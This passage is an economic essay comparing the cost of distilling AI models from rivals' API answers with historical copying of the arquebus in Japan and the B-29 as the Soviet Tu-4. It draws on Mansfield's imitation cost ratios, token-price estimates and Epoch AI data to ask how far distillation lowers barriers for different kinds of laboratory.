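A laboratory that loses access to its teacher model may already have saved a great deal of money and time. Comparing its savings with those of the Tanegashima smiths or Tupolev's engineers requires knowing what each still had to pay for. Economists have a way to measure these remaining costs for ordinary products.

### The imitation cost ratio

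The imitation cost ratio is the cost of copying a product divided by the cost of first developing it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. According to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the ratio averaged about 0.65, and copying took about 70 per cent as long as the original development.

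These costs include research, prototypes, any plant or equipment needed to make the copy, and the start of manufacturing and sales. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the original developer estimated what a copy would cost, and a firm may overestimate how hard its own product is to copy.

The ratios varied widely, with about half of the products below 0.40 or above 0.90. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as developing the original, often because the original firm had know-how, gained from making related products, that no patent disclosed.

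Patents gave limited protection against copying. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 per cent, and competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. For drugs the increase was about 30 per cent, because without a patent a rival could often work out a drug's composition cheaply and start making it. An AI model's answers are a little like a drug, since a rival can train on them directly.

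Nobody can calculate the ratio between the costs of developing and copying the arquebus. European gunmakers developed it over several generations without recording what they spent, and nobody knows what Tokitaka spent on his smiths' work. For the Tu-4, only the American cost is available, about $3 billion for the B-29.

Times are easier to compare. The US Army Air Corps asked for designs early in 1940, and the B-29 first flew in September 1942, about 31 months later. The Tu-4 flew 23 months after Stalin's order, a ratio of about 0.75, which is close to Mansfield's average. The ratio for the J-20 is about 1. A copier with the right people can be much faster. Bicron, which employed former Harshaw staff, grew its 17-inch crystal in a twenty-fifth of the time Harshaw had taken.

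Outsiders can estimate the price of the teacher's answers and the cost of an AI model's final training run. But laboratories rarely publish what they spend on failed experiments, salaries and chips, which probably make up most of the total cost.

### What the answers cost

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million exchanges in total to MiniMax and Moonshot. At the length Lambert assumed in Interconnects, these would contain between 164 and 410 billion tokens. Anthropic's list price at the time was $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models and $25 for the stronger Opus models. The table uses the output price for every token.

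| Laboratory | Tokens | Cost at Sonnet's price | Cost at Opus's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | $0.5–1.3 million | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | $2.0–4.9 million | $3.3–8.1 million |
| Both | 164–410 billion | $2.5–6.2 million | $4.1–10.3 million |

The companies may have paid less than this. Anthropic charged a fifth as much for prompts as for Claude's output, so if half the tokens were prompts, the cost falls by 40 per cent. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. But resellers presumably took a cut. Copying has since become more expensive. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation.

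The number of tokens per exchange is the weakest part of the estimate, and it matters more for the summer's larger campaigns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $23–94 million at the same prices and lengths, but only $2–4 million if each contained 1,000 tokens.

The other costs of building the student model are much higher than the cost of the teacher's answers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for about $6 million, but that figure covers only the final training run of V3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that this run took 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which would cost roughly $10 million at the same price per calculation. At list prices, Moonshot's answers from Claude therefore cost between a twentieth and a fifth as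 much as one successful run.

Laboratories also pay for many runs that never become a product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing on experiments than on final runs. It puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000–200,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost $10–20 million a year. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, worth about 70 times the highest estimate of what its share of the answers cost.

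Training on a teacher model's answers does not remove the need for computing power to do reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related methods, compared with a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese laboratory that did the same would use at least as much computing for these methods as for everything else combined.

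Dividing the price of the answers by the cost of the original model is therefore misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the model cost $300 million and the answers cost $10 million, the ratio would be 0.03, lower than for almost any ordinary product. But Mansfield and his colleagues included the cost of the factory, so a comparable ratio would have to include the cost of the laboratory's chips.

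### The routes side by side

The table compares the smiths' copying and Tupolev's with distillation by a laboratory that already has a pretrained model.

| | Arquebus, Tanegashima | B-29, Soviet Union | Model distilled over an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the sample | High, for two guns | Nothing, since the Soviets kept interned aircraft | From about $100 for a small set of answers to several million dollars |
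| How many the copier can have | Two at first | Three intact aircraft and one wreck | As many answers as the owner allows |
| Skill and plant needed | A swordsmith's forge and one new technique | Some 900 factories and institutes | A pretrained model, chips and experienced engineers |
| Time to a working copy | About two years | 23 months to first flight | Weeks for one skill, months for a new flagship |
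| Quality reached | Some users preferred the copy | Nearly the same, one per cent heavier | Close on some tests, well behind on others |
| Dependence on the maker | A visiting blacksmith, and foreign saltpetre | None for the airframe, though earlier licences helped with the engine | Until the answers are collected, and again for each new generation |
| Cost of each further copy | Iron, wood and weeks of labour | A whole bomber | Almost nothing |

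The last row favours distillation most clearly. Soviet factories had to build all 847 Tu-4s from raw metal. A laboratory that has trained a student can copy its weights as easily as any other file, and if it publishes them, anyone else can too. Users still have to pay for chips to run the model, just as gunners had to buy powder. But each additional developer who wants to build on the student starts with a finished model, whereas a second workshop in Japan still had to make its own guns.

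Collecting more of a model's answers on the same subject soon adds little, and the laboratory copying it still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Similarly, Tupolev's three aircraft contained nearly everything his engineers needed to know about the B-29's structure, and a hundred more would not have shown them how Boeing's factories worked.

How far the barrier fell also depends on who is copying, because some copiers already have most of what the table says they need.

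### A small team with an open-weight model

The barrier has fallen furthest for a team of a few researchers, who can download a model such as Qwen2.5 and train it on a stronger model's answers to gain one skill. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 contained about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000–100,000 at Claude's list prices. The 1,000 examples behind s1 would cost about $100 if they were of similar length. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a team could also run R1 on rented chips to produce such answers.

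Yaita Kinbei needed a forge, years of training and a foreigner's help to make his first usable guns, while a few graduate students can sharply raise a model's mathematics score in weeks. The barrier in this case is clearly lower than it was for the smiths, and far lower than it was for Tupolev, whose project took hundreds of factories.

But the two kinds of copier aren't copying the same amount. The team adds a skill to Qwen, which Alibaba paid to build and then gave away, much as a gunsmith with a good musket might copy only the lock from someone else's. If the cost of Qwen's pretraining counts towards the copy, most of the saving disappears. Much of the fall in the barrier is therefore due to open weights, and the rest to distillation.

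The Straits Times reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. This limitation matters little to a factory that only wants a model to check invoices.

### A well-funded laboratory near the frontier

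Moonshot and Alibaba could build a strong model without distillation, so its value to them depends on how much computing it saves. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that training on a stronger model's answers lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly the American leaders' advantage in computing. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

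There is little evidence for that guess. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the full models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

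If "several times" means three to five, the ratio for computing alone would be 0.2 to 0.33. That is at the low end of the range Mansfield found, but some chemicals and machines were just as cheap to copy. The ratio for the whole project is probably higher, because distillation does less to reduce what the laboratory spends on staff and on building tasks.

It is hard to isolate the effect of distillation by comparing finished models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training computation, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot also released K2.5 almost six months after GPT-5 and could use research published in the meantime. By the same estimates, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 86 times as much computation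 as K2.5, yet it scored slightly lower. Differences in engineering can evidently produce gaps as large as those attributed to distillation.

Laboratories can also catch up by copying a rival's ideas, without using its model's answers. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a competing model, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and may have needed about half the computing. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that something works saves a copier many failed experiments, and the original developer can't withhold that knowledge once it has released the product.

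The lag between leaders and followers can help check these estimates but cannot replace them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two averages cover different groups of models and different periods, so they do not show that the lag has shortened.

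Changes in the gap don't closely match the timing of the known campaigns. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that works on technology and national security, shows the gap on Epoch's index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The largest campaigns Anthropic has counted came later, in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 scored 158 against Claude Fable 5's 163. The gap may have narrowed for many reasons, and SCSP warns that test scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

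Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese laboratories' lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be shortening the lag by up to about half a year. Remarks by Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offer some support. He told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He had an obvious reason to explain a disappointing model this way, but he was also admitting that his own policy had slowed the company.

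Distillation has probably not lowered the barrier for these laboratories further than copying the B-29 lowered it for the Tu-4's builders. Soviet industry could not quickly develop pressurised cabins and remotely aimed guns on its own, and the copy gave it both within two years. R1-Zero showed that a laboratory with a strong pretrained model can train it to reason without a teacher model, so distillation mostly lets such a laboratory do sooner what it could do anyway. The laboratory's lag is much shorter than that of the Soviets, whose Tu-4 first flew almost three years after the B-29's first combat mission. But a model may be out of date within a year, whereas a bomber stayed useful for years.

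This judgement would change if Epoch AI's guess proved too low. A tenfold saving on computing, across many subjects, would put the ratio well below that of most products in Mansfield's sample. Nobody has published an experiment at that scale, and only a laboratory with a large budget could run one.

### A newcomer without a base model

Suppose a company has engineers and some money but no pretrained model of its own and no open-weight model it can use. A teacher model's answers help it very little, because it first has to pretrain a model on trillions of tokens.

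A newcomer could in theory buy its pretraining tokens from a teacher. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The same amount of text from Claude would cost $230–390 million at early 2026 prices, more than twenty times the estimated cost of K2.5's final run. Web text is far cheaper, so the newcomer would collect its own, as every other developer does. Distillation has therefore hardly lowered the barrier to pretraining.

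A new AI company that cannot use someone else's model resembles the Native gunsmiths of New England, who had plenty of guns but no ironworks. It faces a much higher barrier than Yaita did, because Japan already had smiths who could weld a barrel. Money is only part of that barrier, since export controls also limit which chips a Chinese company can buy.

Most newcomers can download a model, which puts them in the same position as the small team. Their barrier therefore depends on whether other companies keep publishing weights. Epoch AI notes that companies have changed their minds in both directions. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay praising open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company was moving towards closed ones. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. If most developers stopped publishing, older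 weights would stay in circulation, but newcomers would start increasingly far behind.

### Whether a copier can overtake the original

Japanese gunsmiths improved the Portuguese design themselves and made guns that many samurai preferred to the originals. Distillers disagree about whether they can do something similar. Hindustan Times, citing the Chinese technology blog LatePost, reports that Zhang told ByteDance's staff that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that truly surpassing the leaders would be difficult. Some Chinese laboratory heads also fear that relying on distillation will keep China permanently in second place.

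A newer student model with better data and its own reinforcement learning can surpass an older teacher, although Interconnected makes the stronger claim that a student can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, and he thinks much of that lead came from training Sonnet on Opus's outputs. But Anthropic owned both models and could spend as much as it liked on the student.

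A student could also get ahead by learning from several teachers. The American agencies write that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each leading American model. A student that learned programming from Claude and mathematics from GPT could, in principle, be better overall than either, without beating Claude at programming or GPT at mathematics. But the experiments in which students learned badly from strong teachers suggest that combining teachers would be difficult.

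To take the lead, a laboratory needs a model that can do something none of its teachers can do yet. Epoch AI argues that only new methods and better data can achieve this, and that the laboratories with the most computing have an advantage in finding them, because testing a new method at scale takes many chips. It also argues that a laboratory that has caught up cheaply needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead. So far none has managed it, and every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from an American company.

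Leading AI companies can also limit what copiers learn by keeping their strongest models for internal use or selected customers, so that outsiders can learn only from weaker ones. The Portuguese could in principle have stopped selling their newest guns, but they could not keep improving guns they had already sold out of the buyers' reach. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have also suggested, according to Hindustan Times, that if AI models ever build their own successors, the work may rely on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have.

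Copiers also depend on somebody continuing to pay for originals. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that if rivals can copy a product for much less than it cost to develop, firms have little reason to develop new ones. Mansfield found that firms kept introducing products even though others could copy them for about two thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to profit anyway. American AI companies have also kept introducing products so far. But Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up 5–7 per cent of its revenue through its measures against distillation, so it evidently expects the copying to cost it more.

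### Copies of copies

Guns often reached Japanese workshops indirectly. The smiths at Negoro or Kunitomo, for example, may have worked from a copy made at Tanegashima. Similarly, some AI models are now distilled from models that were themselves distilled.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and reuse them freely. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, the company pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned it on text from open-weight teacher models, including Kimi K2.5. It put most of its remaining computing into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

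Anthropic says that Moonshot collected Claude's answers before or around the release of Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on them, some of Claude's habits may have passed through K2.5 into Inkling, and may pass on to anyone who trains a model on Inkling's answers. No one has shown that this happened. Epoch AI mentions one way to trace whether one model learned from another, which is to compare the words and phrases that each uses unusually often, but it is unsure how much to trust this method.

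If each student only imitated the one before it, ability would probably fall with each copy. Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4 to 24.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which closed 58 per cent of its gap with DeepSeek-V3.2. A second copy of Qwen3-32B that learned from the first, and closed the same share of the smaller gap, would reach about 15.5 per cent. Real chains may not follow this pattern, since weaker models were sometimes better teachers in the same experiments.

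Practical tests stop copying errors from building up in both guns and models. A smith who copies a worn copy repeats its faults, but he can fire his gun, see where the shot goes and correct the barrel. Reinforcement learning corrects a student model in a similar way, because its score depends on whether its program runs, regardless of what its teacher would have written. Inkling's 30 million attempts probably account for much more of its ability than K2.5's text does, though Thinking Machines Lab would have found it harder to start without that text.

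Chains of distillation also make copying harder for the original maker to control. Anthropic can close an account, but it cannot stop anyone from distilling a published model that was itself distilled from Claude. Copiers can also avoid contact with the owner. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with American models. Those customers' accounts are legitimate, so the model's owner has nothing suspicious to detect.
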